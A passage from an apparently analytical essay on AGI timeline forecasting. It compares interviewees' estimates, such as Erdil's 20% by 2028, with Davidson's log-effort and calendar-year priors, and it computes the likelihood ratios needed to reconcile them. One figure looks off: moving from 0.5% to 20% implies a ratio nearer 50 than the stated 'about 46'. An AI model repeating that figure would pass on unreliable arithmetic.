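The events differ, but that mostly widens the gap. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so AGI should be at least as likely by the same date. Full automation may also be a higher bar, if it includes physical work. These four are a podcaster and people he chose to interview, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion. Still, even Erdil, the most cautious of them about the next two years, gives an estimate 20 times the log-effort figure.

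Choosing between calendar years and doublings cannot close a gap that size. Cumulative effort would have to double another 29 times for the log-effort count to give a 50% chance of AGI. For the count to give Erdil's 20% by the end of 2028, cumulative effort would have to grow about 145-fold in two years.

The rest must come from evidence that Davidson's method leaves out. To move from 1.0% to 20%, a forecaster must think that today's AI systems, including those that solve famous open problems in mathematics, are about 24 times as likely to exist if AGI is less than two years away as if it is not. A forecaster who starts from the calendar count's 0.5% must think they are about 46 times as likely. The choice of unit still changes this ratio about twofold, but Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have seen the same AI systems, differ by more than that.
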